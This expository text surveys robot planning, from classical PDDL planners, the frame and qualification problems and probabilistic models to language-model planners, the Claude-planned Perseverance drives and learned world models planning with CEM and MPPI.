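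Bonet and Geffner point out that the shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real plan, but that finding it is too hard to do at every state. Their planner, HSP, used a quicker estimate that counts the steps needed for each goal separately and adds them up. Suppose a robot has to drive to the kitchen, then switch on the kettle and open a cupboard. HSP counts two steps for the kettle and two for the cupboard, so it counts the drive twice and gets 4. Hoffmann and Nebel's planner, FF, extracts a relaxed plan, which contains the drive once, and correctly gets 3. FF can do this quickly because it accepts any relaxed plan, not just the shortest.

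No heuristic removes the underlying difficulty. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and computer scientists expect that no method can solve all of them quickly.

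Part of the proof is a way to save memory. A problem with 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible states, and the shortest plan may visit a large share of them, so storing the whole plan can take too much memory. To check whether a plan of at most N steps connects two states, a program can instead try every possible halfway state and check each half the same way. It then stores only about log N states at once, but it can take an enormous amount of time.

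Deciding whether a plan exists remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Much of the difficulty comes from actions that delete facts. Bylander shows that the problem becomes easy if actions only add facts and preconditions only require facts to be true. FF solves this easier problem at every state.

These results concern the worst case, though Bylander thought them discouraging for general-purpose planners. Hoffmann and Nebel found that almost all the standard test problems had a simple structure, and that in principle a planner could find some plan for them in polynomial time. Planners have also kept improving. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) reran 29 planners from past competitions on modern computers, with 30 minutes per problem and problems from 42 domains. HSP (1998) solved 37 problems, FF (2000) solved 537,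 and the best planner from 2023 solved 953. Language models can now compete on such problems too. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) report that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 problems, while the best conventional planner solved 234.

### Three assumptions, and a mug that breaks them

These planners are fast because they rely on three assumptions: the initial state is known, every action has exactly the effects in its description, and only the robot's actions change the world.

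A planner that knows the initial state can track one state at a time. Otherwise, it would have to find a plan that works from every state the robot might be in. On the errand, the robot may have last seen the mug an hour ago. If somebody has since put it in the dishwasher, "mug at table" is false before the plan begins, and the error carries into every later row of the table above.

A plan can be a simple sequence of actions when each action has a predictable outcome. If each of ten actions could turn out in two ways, a complete plan would need instructions for as many as 1,024 different sequences of outcomes. The pick-up action above always ends with the robot holding the mug, but a real gripper can also close on air, push the mug across the table or break the handle off.

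The third assumption lets a planner rely on a fact until the robot itself changes it. It also means that planning time doesn't matter, because nothing changes while the robot plans. But a person can take the mug while the robot is still driving from the hall, or put a laptop on the counter where the robot was going to set the mug down.

A designer can fix some of this within PDDL. For example, a "look" action could add the fact "mug location known", and the driving action could require that fact. But a classical planner would then make a similar assumption, that looking always finds the mug.

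### The frame problem

An action leaves most of the world unchanged, and the difficulty of representing this in logic is called the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes illustrate it with an earlier system by Cordell Green, which treated planning purely as theorem proving. Green's system needed a special axiom to establish that objects stay put when the robot moves, and after each move it might have to prove again that a particular box was still where it had been. With 50 actions and 200 facts, a designer could need up to 10,000 statements about what each action leaves unchanged.

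STRIPS handles the frame problem with a convention. An action's description names only the facts that the action changes, and the planner assumes that every other fact stays the same. PDDL uses the same convention, which works so well that people writing PDDL rarely have to think about the frame problem.

They do have to think about side effects, because under this convention the model predicts that anything an action doesn't mention stays the same. Suppose there is a teaspoon in the mug. The pick-up and put-down actions above don't mention spoons, so after the delivery the model still records the spoon as on the table. A later plan to fetch the spoon will send the robot to the wrong room, even though its sensors worked correctly.

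In an example from the PDDL manual, a person has to take a briefcase and a dictionary to the office but leave at home a paycheck that is in the briefcase. The action for moving the briefcase has a conditional effect that also moves everything inside it, so a correct plan has to take the paycheck out first. If the designer left out that effect, the model would predict that the paycheck stays at home when the briefcase goes to the office.

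Facts that depend on other facts cause similar trouble. "The mug is next to the sugar bowl" follows from the positions of both objects and may become false when either one moves. Nilsson and Fikes handled this by storing each derived fact with the basic facts that support it. When an action deletes one of those basic facts, STRIPS stops relying on the derived fact.

### The qualification problem

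The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged. The qualification problem, which concerns what an action needs in order to work, has no equally convenient answer.

*Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) uses the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. A designer can keep adding requirements until the rule for using the boat is almost impossible to apply, and readers will still be able to think of another. McCarthy imagines explaining a river-crossing puzzle to an irritating listener who objects that the boat might leak and then, once the puzzle rules out leaks, that a sea monster might swallow it.

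The pick-up action for the mug has three preconditions: the robot is at the right place, the mug is there, and the gripper is empty. It should probably also require that the mug isn't full of hot coffee, stuck to the table, wet from the dishwasher, or in somebody's hand, and that the gripper's motor hasn't overheated. All of these problems are plausible in a busy house, but few designers would write a precondition for every one.

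A designer can't finish the list of an action's preconditions by working harder, for two reasons. First, the action requires that nothing prevent it, and things the designer hasn't named might do so. The model has no fact for "stuck by syrup" until somebody adds one, and the planner can't consider a possibility it can't represent. Second, each new condition brings others. If the mug has to be dry, the robot needs a way to check, and the check works only if the light is good enough and the camera lens is clean. A model with fifty preconditions would be more accurate than one with three, but checking them all might take the robot too long.

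McCarthy proposed giving each action the general condition that nothing prevents it. Under one of his rules for toy blocks, moving one block onto another leaves it there unless something prevents the move. Separate rules list the known obstacles, such as another block on top. The program then applies circumscription, a form of reasoning that treats the obstacles implied by the program's facts as the only ones. If those facts imply no obstacle, the program concludes that the move will work. It withdraws that conclusion if a fact added later implies an obstacle. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise never invalidates an existing proof.

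This makes the rules usable but not complete. McCarthy says explicitly that the conclusion is right only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. Assuming this is a fair convention in a puzzle, but he calls it a conjecture for somebody standing on a real river bank. An ordinary PDDL planner relies on a cruder version of the same conjecture whenever it treats the listed preconditions as sufficient.

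Learning action models from examples may save designers some of this work. Research on this is active, and ICAPS (2026), the main conference on automated planning, gave its best paper award to a method for learning action models from visual recordings. But a model can be learned only for conditions that made a difference in the examples, so a robot whose examples include no sticky tables has no data on how stickiness affects its actions.

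### Markov decision processes: several possible outcomes

A designer who can't list everything that might stop a grasp can still record how often grasps fail. A Markov decision process (MDP) represents this with transition probabilities, as the model of Kaelbling and colleagues does, but assumes that the current state is known. Its solution is a policy, which gives the robot an action for every state in the model, including those that follow a failure.

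Suppose the robot can grasp the mug by the rim or by the handle. A rim grasp takes 5 seconds and succeeds 80% of the time, but 10% of the time it leaves the mug where it was, and 10% of the time it knocks the mug onto the floor. A handle grasp takes 15 seconds and also succeeds 80% of the time, but otherwise leaves the mug where it was. A PDDL model that gives both grasps the effect "holding mug" provides no reason to prefer one over the other.

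In an MDP, the designer also has to give each outcome a score. Let a successful grasp be worth 100 points and each second cost one point. If V is the expected score from trying the handle until it works, then V = −15 + 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × V, because one attempt in five puts the robot back where it started. This gives V = 81.25. The same method gives the value of the rim grasp, which depends on how bad a broken mug is:

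| Grasp | A broken mug scores 0 | A broken mug scores −50 |
|---|---|---|
| By the rim | 83.3 | 77.8 |
| By the handle | 81.3 | 81.3 |

The robot should grab the rim if nobody minds about the mug and use the handle if somebody does.

Planning with probabilities takes more computation, because a policy has to cover every state the robot might reach, and each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states. The probabilities also have to be estimated, which is hard for rare events. An accident that happens once in a thousand grasps probably won't occur in a hundred trials, though it may be the one that matters most. A measured success rate reflects every cause of failure that came up during the trials, including those nobody listed, which is a real advantage over a list of preconditions. But it holds only under similar conditions, so an 80% rate measured on dry mugs doesn't apply to a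 mug just out of the dishwasher.

### Partially observable processes: is the mug on the table?

An MDP still assumes that the robot knows which state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that assumption and uses a belief state, like the office robot of Kaelbling and colleagues. A more realistic version of the earlier calculation for an apparently empty table also allows for someone moving the mug and for the camera reporting a mug that isn't there.

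Suppose the robot sets off from the hall 80% sure that the mug is on the table. While it drives, there is a 10% chance that somebody takes the mug away, and nobody will bring it back. When the robot arrives, before it looks, it should be 72% sure that the mug is on the table (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72).

Then the robot takes a picture. If the mug is there, the robot's vision software reports a mug 90% of the time. If the mug isn't there, the software still reports one 5% of the time, perhaps because it mistakes a sugar bowl for a mug.

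- If the software reports a mug, the new belief is (0.72 × 0.9) / (0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.05), or about 98%. The robot should go ahead and grasp.
- If it reports no mug, the new belief is (0.72 × 0.1) / (0.72 × 0.1 + 0.28 × 0.95), or about 21%. The robot should look again or search elsewhere.

The calculation handles two of the three broken assumptions, since it allows for a wrong initial belief and for a person who moves things. The same framework also covers the third, where the effects of the robot's own actions are uncertain.

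However, the update is only as accurate as its probabilities. If the robot takes a second picture from the same spot and again detects no mug, the same formula reduces the belief from 21% to about 3%. That is correct if the two pictures are independent chances to see the mug. If a cereal box is hiding the mug, the second picture adds almost no information, and the robot becomes nearly certain of something false. To avoid this, the designer has to foresee that the view might be blocked and include that in the state, so the qualification problem now arises in listing the states instead of the preconditions.

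Planning with beliefs also takes much more computation than updating them. The robot has to prepare for every observation it might get after every action it might take. With five actions and two possible observations, each step can go ten ways, and ten steps can go ten billion ways. Practical systems therefore look only a few steps ahead, consider a sample of the possibilities, or keep beliefs about only a few important facts and treat the rest as known.

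### Task and motion planning: can the arm reach it?

All the models so far treat "robot at table" as a single fact, even though the robot could be on any side of the table. If it stops at the corner farthest from the mug, the model still allows the plan's next action, but the robot can't physically perform it. Wang and colleagues gained most from fixing this mistake.

Combined task and motion planning links the search for a sequence of actions to a search for the movements that carry them out. For "pick up mug", the geometric part of the planner has to find a place for the robot's base, a way to hold the mug, joint angles that put the gripper in position, and a collision-free path for the arm. If it finds all four, the action stays in the plan. If it fails because the cereal box is in the way, it can return a new fact, "the cereal box blocks the mug", to the symbolic search, which can then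 add a step that moves the box.

The two searches can't simply run one after the other, because choices made early in the plan limit later options. Grasping the mug from above may be the easiest way to lift it, but if the mug has to go on a low shelf, there may be no room above it for the hand, and the robot will have to go back and choose a side grasp. Neither a symbolic plan without geometry nor a motion planner that considers only the current step can reveal this problem.

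These checks are slow compared with editing a list of facts. With ten base positions, ten grasps and ten places to put the mug, there are a thousand combinations for one pick-up and put-down, and each may need its own path search. Many planners sample positions and grasps at random and can miss a combination that works, so a failed search doesn't prove that the action is impossible. Somebody has to decide how long the planner should search before abandoning a plan.

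Even when the arm's path passes the collision check, it can fail in the real kitchen, because the planner tests it only against a geometric model. If the model places the mug 3 cm from its true position, or lacks a glass that the camera couldn't see, the arm may hit the mug or the glass.

### What a valid plan proves

Unlike most things robots do, planning produces a result that another program can check completely. Corrêa and colleagues checked the language models' plans with VAL, a standard validator for PDDL. A validator starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and tests whether the final state satisfies the goal. A plan that passes is valid regardless of how it was produced.

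The four-step mug plan would pass. It would also pass if the mug were glued to the table, because the validator uses the same PDDL description as the planner, and that description has no fact about glue. The validator shows only that the mug will end up on the counter if the initial facts are true, each action does exactly what its description specifies, and nothing else interferes. A proof that no plan exists also applies only to the model. If the designer never wrote an action for opening doors, a planner can prove that a robot behind a closed door can't fetch the mug, even if the robot could push the door open.

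If a robot carries out a valid plan and the mug is still on the table, the search was not at fault, and at least one of the plan's assumptions was false. An engineer can check in turn whether the mug was where the initial state specified, whether the gripper did what the pick-up action predicts, and whether somebody else moved something.

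## Language models as planners

An engineer who traces a failed errand to a false assumption has to correct the action model by hand, one fact at a time. Large language models might reduce that work. They learn from large amounts of text, including a lot about kitchens, tools and spilled drinks, so they can supply knowledge about actions that nobody has added to the robot's model.

Engineers use them for planning in three ways. On the mug errand, a language model can:

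- write the plan itself, from "drive to the table" to "put down the mug"
- translate "bring me my mug" into PDDL and leave the search to a classical planner
- choose the robot's next skill from a fixed list, one step at a time

A validator can reject a language model's invalid plan before the robot moves, provided there is an action model to check it against. If the language model mistranslates the task, the result is a valid plan for the wrong task, which the validator will pass. If the language model chooses skills directly, the robot executes a bad choice unless something else stops it.

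### SayCan: choosing a skill that is useful and possible

In 2022, language models often gave sensible advice that a robot couldn't follow. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, use the example of a person who has spilled a drink and asks for help. A language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, whether or not there is one in the room. Their system, SayCan, which they built at Google, let the model choose only from skills the robot had already learned, such as "find a sponge". For each skill, it multiplied two probabilities:

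score = P(the skill is a useful next step, given the request) × P(the skill will succeed, given the current state)

The language model supplied the probability that a skill was useful. The program gave it the request and read off the probability it assigned to each skill's name as the next line of the robot's answer. A separate network, trained on successful and failed practice attempts, estimated from the camera image whether the skill would succeed.

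Suppose somebody has spilled a drink, and the sponge is on a far counter where the robot can't see it. The scores might be:

| Skill | Useful | Will succeed now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

With the language model alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't in front of it. SayCan first sends it to find a sponge, adds "find a sponge" to the text, and recalculates the scores. With the sponge in view, the grasp's chance of success might rise to 0.8, giving "pick up the sponge" the highest score. The cycle ends when "done" scores highest. The project page for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* shows a real case in which the success estimate overrode the language model in this way.

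SayCan's success estimate does the job of preconditions in PDDL. Like other measured success rates, it reflects only causes of failure that came up in practice, and only those the camera can see. It doesn't predict the state a skill will leave behind, so SayCan can't look two steps ahead.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 requests, and human raters judged the choice of skills separately from the robot's performance. In the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose the right skills for 84% of requests and the robot completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%, so the change of room affected execution more than planning. The gap between planning and execution was widest for requests that involved drawers, where all 21 plans were right but the robot completed a third of them.

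Without the success estimates, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the remaining errors to the language model and 35% to the success estimates. On long tasks, the usual mistake was stopping early, for example after bringing one of two objects.

SayCan also had no proper way to detect a failed skill. It added each skill's name to the text whether or not the skill had worked, so after a missed grasp the text still listed the sponge as picked up. The next camera image might lower the success estimate for the next skill, but the language model received no information about the miss.

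### The case that language models can't plan

Most of SayCan's tasks needed little search, because the robot only had to find things, pick them up and bring them to somebody. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) argued that tasks like these hide a weakness. In their account, a planner must know which actions exist and what each one requires and changes, and must arrange those actions so that none spoils another. Language models had looked good at planning weddings and meals, which mostly takes knowledge of the actions. Valmeekam and colleagues supplied that knowledge in the prompt and tested whether the models could arrange the actions.

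Their simplest test was Blocksworld, where the planner restacks three to five coloured blocks, moving one at a time. GPT-4, the best model they tried, solved 206 of 600 problems when the prompt included a worked example and 210 when it didn't. Human volunteers did much better. The researchers then replaced the names of the actions and objects with misleading ones, which makes no difference to a classical planner. GPT-4 solved 26 of these problems with an example and one without. Across all the domains, it solved about 12% of problems on average.

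The collapse suggested that GPT-4 was matching familiar patterns of words. Even after training on 1,000 solved problems, an older model, GPT-3, solved only about 20% of the test problems.

Valmeekam and colleagues found a use for language models' faulty plans. LPG, a classical planner that repairs flawed plans, needed fewer search steps when it started from one of these plans than from an empty or random one. Plans also improved when the researchers used the validator VAL to find errors and sent those errors back to the model. Subbarao Kambhampati, who took part in the study, and others later argued that language models can't plan but can help programs that do.

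### Frontier models on 360 new tasks

The first half of that claim is now out of date. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, so that no model could have seen the answers. Many were far harder than the 2023 tasks. Some Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps.

Each language model received the full PDDL action model and task, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The researchers checked the language models' plans with VAL, then repeated the experiment with every name replaced by a random string.

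| Planner | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (older classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is small. With one attempt per task, some of it could be luck, since Gemini solved four more tasks in the Transport domain with scrambled names than with ordinary ones. Results also varied widely between domains. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with 31.

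The results with scrambled names are harder to dismiss. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks when the names were scrambled, so it still relied heavily on the meaning of words. Gemini solved about 6% fewer.

Recognising familiar puzzles may also have helped Gemini. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight scrambled domains from their structure and never recognised the other four. For example, it identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from the rules alone. If memories of similar puzzles explained Gemini's success, scrambling should have hurt it much more in the domains it didn't recognise, but its net loss was seven tasks in each group.

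The language models needed far more computing than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Gemini generated much more reasoning text on the scrambled tasks, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, and they say classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one. A language model is also not guaranteed to produce a valid plan, or to find a plan if one exists. An engineer who already has a good PDDL model therefore has little reason to replace the classical planner, except perhaps in domains where that planner keeps failing.

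The result also does not extend to every language model. In *A complementary study on PlanGPT*, Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier (2026) retested a small model that its developers had trained separately for each domain, and found it no better than a simple greedy search.

### Translating a request into PDDL

A language model can also leave the search to a classical planner and write only the planner's input. This is easiest when an engineer has already written the action model and the language model adds only the goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested this on informal goals written by video game testers. All six models got more than 92% right, and the best got 96%. The failures came from ambiguous wording and goals that the domain's vocabulary couldn't express well.

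An accuracy of 96% is probably fine for a game tester. A household robot with the same error rate, given ten requests a day, would pursue a wrong goal about once every two and a half days, and its planner could not detect the error. If there are two mugs in the kitchen and the translation names the wrong one, the search, validation and delivery can all succeed and the robot will still bring the wrong mug.

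Silveira and Martins (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, found that counting how often a planner finds a plan can substantially overstate how often the translation from natural language to PDDL was right. A PDDL file can be grammatical and have a solution while misstating the goal, the objects or the initial state.

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use language-model agents for the whole translation from English to PDDL. An orchestrator agent turns an English description into structured data and then into a PDDL action model and problem, which a classical planner tries to solve. The orchestrator reads the error logs and calls another agent to make repairs, such as correcting the syntax or restoring a constraint the translation left out. The orchestrator can also write new instructions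 for an agent to suit the case. The system allows up to four rounds of repair. La Malfa and colleagues later extended the paper to newer models.

How much the system adds depends on the model inside it. On four sets of problems from PlanBench, a standard planning benchmark, GPT-5.4 alone solved between 7% and 49%. With the agents and the classical planner, it solved 90% of one set and all of the other three. Gemini 3 Flash alone solved about 97% or more of each set and gained nothing from the system. On some hard Sokoban problems, the system lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 78% to 20% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68%. A model that can solve a puzzle directly may still make mistakes when it has to write out the rules.

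A smaller language model graded the plans on PlanBench inconsistently. When La Malfa and colleagues had it grade the same set of GPT-5.4's answers three times, the success rate varied by up to 10 percentage points. This variation is too small to explain GPT-5.4's gains, but it could explain differences of a few points.

### Can a language model write the action model?

Corrêa and colleagues' tasks include a correct action model, a complete initial state and an exact goal. PlanBench also specifies the preconditions and effects of its actions. A robot in a kitchen has no such description. Gemini's 245 solved tasks are good evidence that it can search for a plan, but no evidence about whether it can predict what a gripper will do to a wet mug.

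One can reasonably argue that this understates the abilities of language models. Valmeekam and colleagues distinguished knowledge about actions, which was supposed to be language models' strength, from arranging those actions into plans, which was supposed to be their weakness. If their ability to arrange actions has caught up, language models might now be good at both. A language model might keep a full mug upright even though no precondition requires it, but a PDDL benchmark gives no credit for that. Testing this argument requires tasks in which the model has to work out the preconditions and effects for itself.

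Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *PDDLCoder*. Their system received an ordinary description of the task, with the names of the actions, the objects, the starting situation and the goal, but no preconditions or effects. It wrote PDDL files, ran a classical planner, and revised the files when something went wrong. A separate prompt reviewed each plan for common-sense mistakes, such as moving a ring that has another ring on top of it. The researchers then ran the final plan in a simulator whose rules the system had never received.

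On 106 problems in four domains, 89.6% of the plans worked. Language models that wrote plans directly reached at most 74.5%, and earlier methods for writing PDDL, which the researchers adapted for the test, reached 45.3%. The researchers used open-weight models, so the best closed models might do better at direct planning.

Three of the four domains, including the Tower of Hanoi, are long-standing benchmarks, and the models' training data may well have included PDDL versions of them. The fourth, which involves moving rings between pegs, was new. The simulator is also a limited stand-in for reality because it runs on hand-written PDDL. A plan that succeeds in it shows only that the language model reconstructed a human designer's rules well enough.

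Kamale and Berenson (2026), in *PDDL-ART*, come closer to a robot. A vision-language model receives one recorded demonstration of a task, a short description, and the names of the available actions, and it writes the whole PDDL model. Several checks follow:

- A parser tests the grammar.
- A planner tests whether a plan exists. An empty plan also counts as an error, because it means that the goal was already true at the start.
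- The vision-language model compares the initial state with the first image, and the plan with the task description.
- A simulated robot carries out the plan, and any failure goes back to the model as a reason to revise the PDDL. The plan may, for instance, have the robot pick up an apple while its gripper is already holding something.

On simulated household and engine-maintenance tasks, this method succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a vision-language model that planned directly. The final check matters most for the gap between model and reality because it is the only one that compares the action model with what happens when a robot acts. However, this check runs in simulation, and the demonstration includes the position of every relevant object, which a real robot would have to estimate. A single successful demonstration also contains no failed grasps to learn from.

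These two studies make it plausible that language models can replace much of the manual work of writing action models. They don't yet show that the resulting models work in a real kitchen. Repeated checking improved the models a lot, which suggests that first drafts are unreliable.

### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove on Mars by following waypoints from Claude, Anthropic's language model. It drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover as it drives. Human planners normally study the terrain and send waypoints in advance, usually no more than 100 metres apart.

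Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and planned a path around the hazards. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

Before the commands were sent, JPL ran them on a digital twin of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, partly to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Engineers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. One stretch ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. The engineers had ground-level images that showed the ripples more clearly than anything Claude had received, and they divided that stretch into shorter segments.

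That correction dealt with a possible state error. Claude had less complete information about the corridor than the engineers did, and it could not have supplied the missing images by criticizing its own work. Sand is also a serious hazard. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

Another safeguard was the rover's own navigation system, AutoNav, which photographs the ground as the rover moves, builds a 3D map of hazards, and plots a course between waypoints. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that Perseverance has used AutoNav for more than 90% of its total distance. Claude therefore had to find a safe general route but didn't have to predict every rock. NASA has published an orbital image showing the planned and actual routes of the second drive.

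Two successful drives are too few to estimate how often such a route would fail, particularly since engineers had corrected the plans. The drives do show that a language model can usefully plan for a real robot when other parts of the system compensate for information the model lacks. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect the method to halve the time they spend planning routes. A household robot could use the same kind of simulation and obstacle avoidance, but its owner is unlikely to review every plan if it runs ten errands a day.

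## Learned world models and how planners use them

JPL tested Claude's route on a digital twin that engineers had built for one rover. Building a simulator by hand for every kitchen, with the right weight and friction for every mug, would take far too long. A world model replaces the hand-built simulator with a neural network, trained on recordings, that predicts how the robot's surroundings will change after given actions. A planner can use it to test thousands of possible movements before the robot makes one.

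### What a world model takes in and predicts

Many world models have two parts. An encoder turns a camera image oₜ into a latent state zₜ, a list of numbers that represents the scene. A predictor takes the latent state and an action aₜ and estimates the next latent state. The hat marks a prediction:

zₜ = enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

If the action is to move the gripper 5 cm to the left, the predictor should output the numbers that the encoder would produce from the next image, taken after the move. To look further ahead, the program feeds this prediction back into the predictor along with the next action. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a rollout.

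Each training example consists of an image, the action the robot took, and the image that followed. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use the squared distance between the predicted and actual latent states as the one-step loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

An encoder can minimize this loss by producing the same numbers for every image, which makes the predictions perfect but useless. Researchers call this failure collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent it with a second loss term that pushes the latent states to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. Another solution is to freeze an encoder already trained on other images or video and train only the predictor.

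A model that is accurate one step ahead can still drift over a longer rollout, so some researchers also train on rollouts. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) built a family of world models at Meta, ranging from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. One test was to steer a simulated arm around an obstacle such as a coffee machine. After training on two-step rollouts, larger models often did no better than smaller ones. When the team used ten-step rollouts and added sharper images in the last phase of training, the larger models learned to go around the obstacle.

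A world model can also predict the next image itself, pixel by pixel. An engineer can watch the result, but the network has to reproduce details that don't help the robot grasp a mug, such as the grain of the table and every reflection. A latent predictor only has to predict what the encoder keeps. This is less work because the predictor doesn't have to generate a realistic picture, even though the encoder's output is sometimes larger than the image. LeWorldModel reduces an image to 192 numbers, but Meta's encoder in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) turns a colour image with about 197,000 values into about 360,000 numbers.

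The encoder may also discard information the robot needs. When Maes and colleagues turned LeWorldModel's rollouts back into pictures, the general layout was right, but details such as the gripper's angle were partly lost.

### The cross-entropy method, step by step

In most of these systems, the goal is a picture of the finished task, such as the mug on the counter. The encoder turns it into a goal state z_g, and the planner looks for actions whose rollout ends as close to z_g as possible. For a plan of H steps, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, use this cost:

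C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

The usual way to search for a low cost is the cross-entropy method (CEM). Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Features*, give the settings for several simulated tasks, in which a plan has 25 actions and the predictor handles five at a time:

1. Start with a bell curve for every number in the plan, with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Sample 300 action sequences from these curves.
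3. Roll out each sequence through the world model.
4. Score each predicted end state by its distance from the goal.
5. Keep the 10 best sequences. (DINO-WM kept 30.)
6. Refit the curves, so that their means and variances match those of the sequences kept.
7. Go back to step 2. After 30 rounds, use the final means as the plan.

One decision therefore takes 9,000 rollouts.

For example, suppose the gripper has to move 8 cm to the right, and the planner samples moves of −6, −2, 1, 3, 5 and 9 cm. If the model is accurate, the moves of 5 and 9 cm end closest to the goal. Their mean is 7 cm and their standard deviation is 2 cm, so the next samples fall mostly between 5 and 9 cm. If the best two of those are 7.5 and 8.5 cm, the mean becomes 8 cm and the standard deviation falls to 0.5 cm.

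Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples sequences and rolls them out, but it keeps all of them and gives better ones more weight. The weight of sequence i depends on its cost Cᵢ:

wᵢ = exp(−Cᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−Cⱼ/λ)

A small λ gives nearly all the weight to the best sequence, while a large λ spreads it more evenly across the sequences. In the example above, with distance in centimetres as the cost and λ = 2, the move of 9 cm gets 64% of the weight, the move of 5 cm gets 23%, and the new mean is 7.2 cm.

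Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, compared CEM and MPPI in simulation with 9,000 rollouts each. CEM did better on most tasks. When a robot arm had to move a cube a short distance, CEM succeeded 74% of the time and MPPI 57%. Doing nothing would have scored 56%, so CEM improved on that by 18 percentage points and MPPI by only one. Sommer and Schilling also trained a network to improve plans directly. It reached 93% with only nine rollouts per decision, but it needs retraining for every new world model.

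*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the search differently. A separate network proposes complete plans and the world model picks one, partly because a long search can find plans that the model wrongly rates as good.

### When a similar picture is a long way from the goal

Latent distance is a questionable measure of progress. If a mug stands just behind a closed glass door, the current image may look almost the same as the goal image, even though the robot still has to open the door, reach in and move the mug.

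Sommer and Schilling tested this with two simulated rooms joined by a doorway, where a point just across the wall can be many steps away. With the same world model, CEM succeeded on distant goals 13% of the time when it used latent distance and 73% of the time when it used a trained network's estimate of the number of steps remaining.

They also prove that perfect predictions wouldn't solve this. Stretching the latent coordinates in one direction and adjusting the predictor to match leaves every prediction as accurate as before, but it can reverse which of two goals is closer. Low prediction error therefore doesn't guarantee that the planner is moving in the right direction.

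### Execute the first actions, then plan again

Most of these systems run closed-loop, using model predictive control. The robot executes the first action or first few actions, takes a new image, and plans again from there. Assran and colleagues execute one action before replanning. Zholus and colleagues plan five actions and execute two, then start the next search from the unused part of the old plan, which cuts search rounds from 15 to 10.

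This corrects for a mug that the gripper has nudged aside, but it helps less when the model itself is wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that a weak grip will hold a wet mug, it may repeat that prediction each time until the robot drops the mug.

### Plan live, train a policy, or generate a video

DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 that controls robots, plan live with CEM. TD-MPC2 also plans live, but it uses MPPI and was designed to earn rewards instead of matching a goal image. It adds a value estimate, a prediction of the reward the robot will collect after the rollout ends, so the planner can account for distant consequences even with a short rollout. Live planners can pursue a new goal without retraining, but they need many rollouts for every decision.

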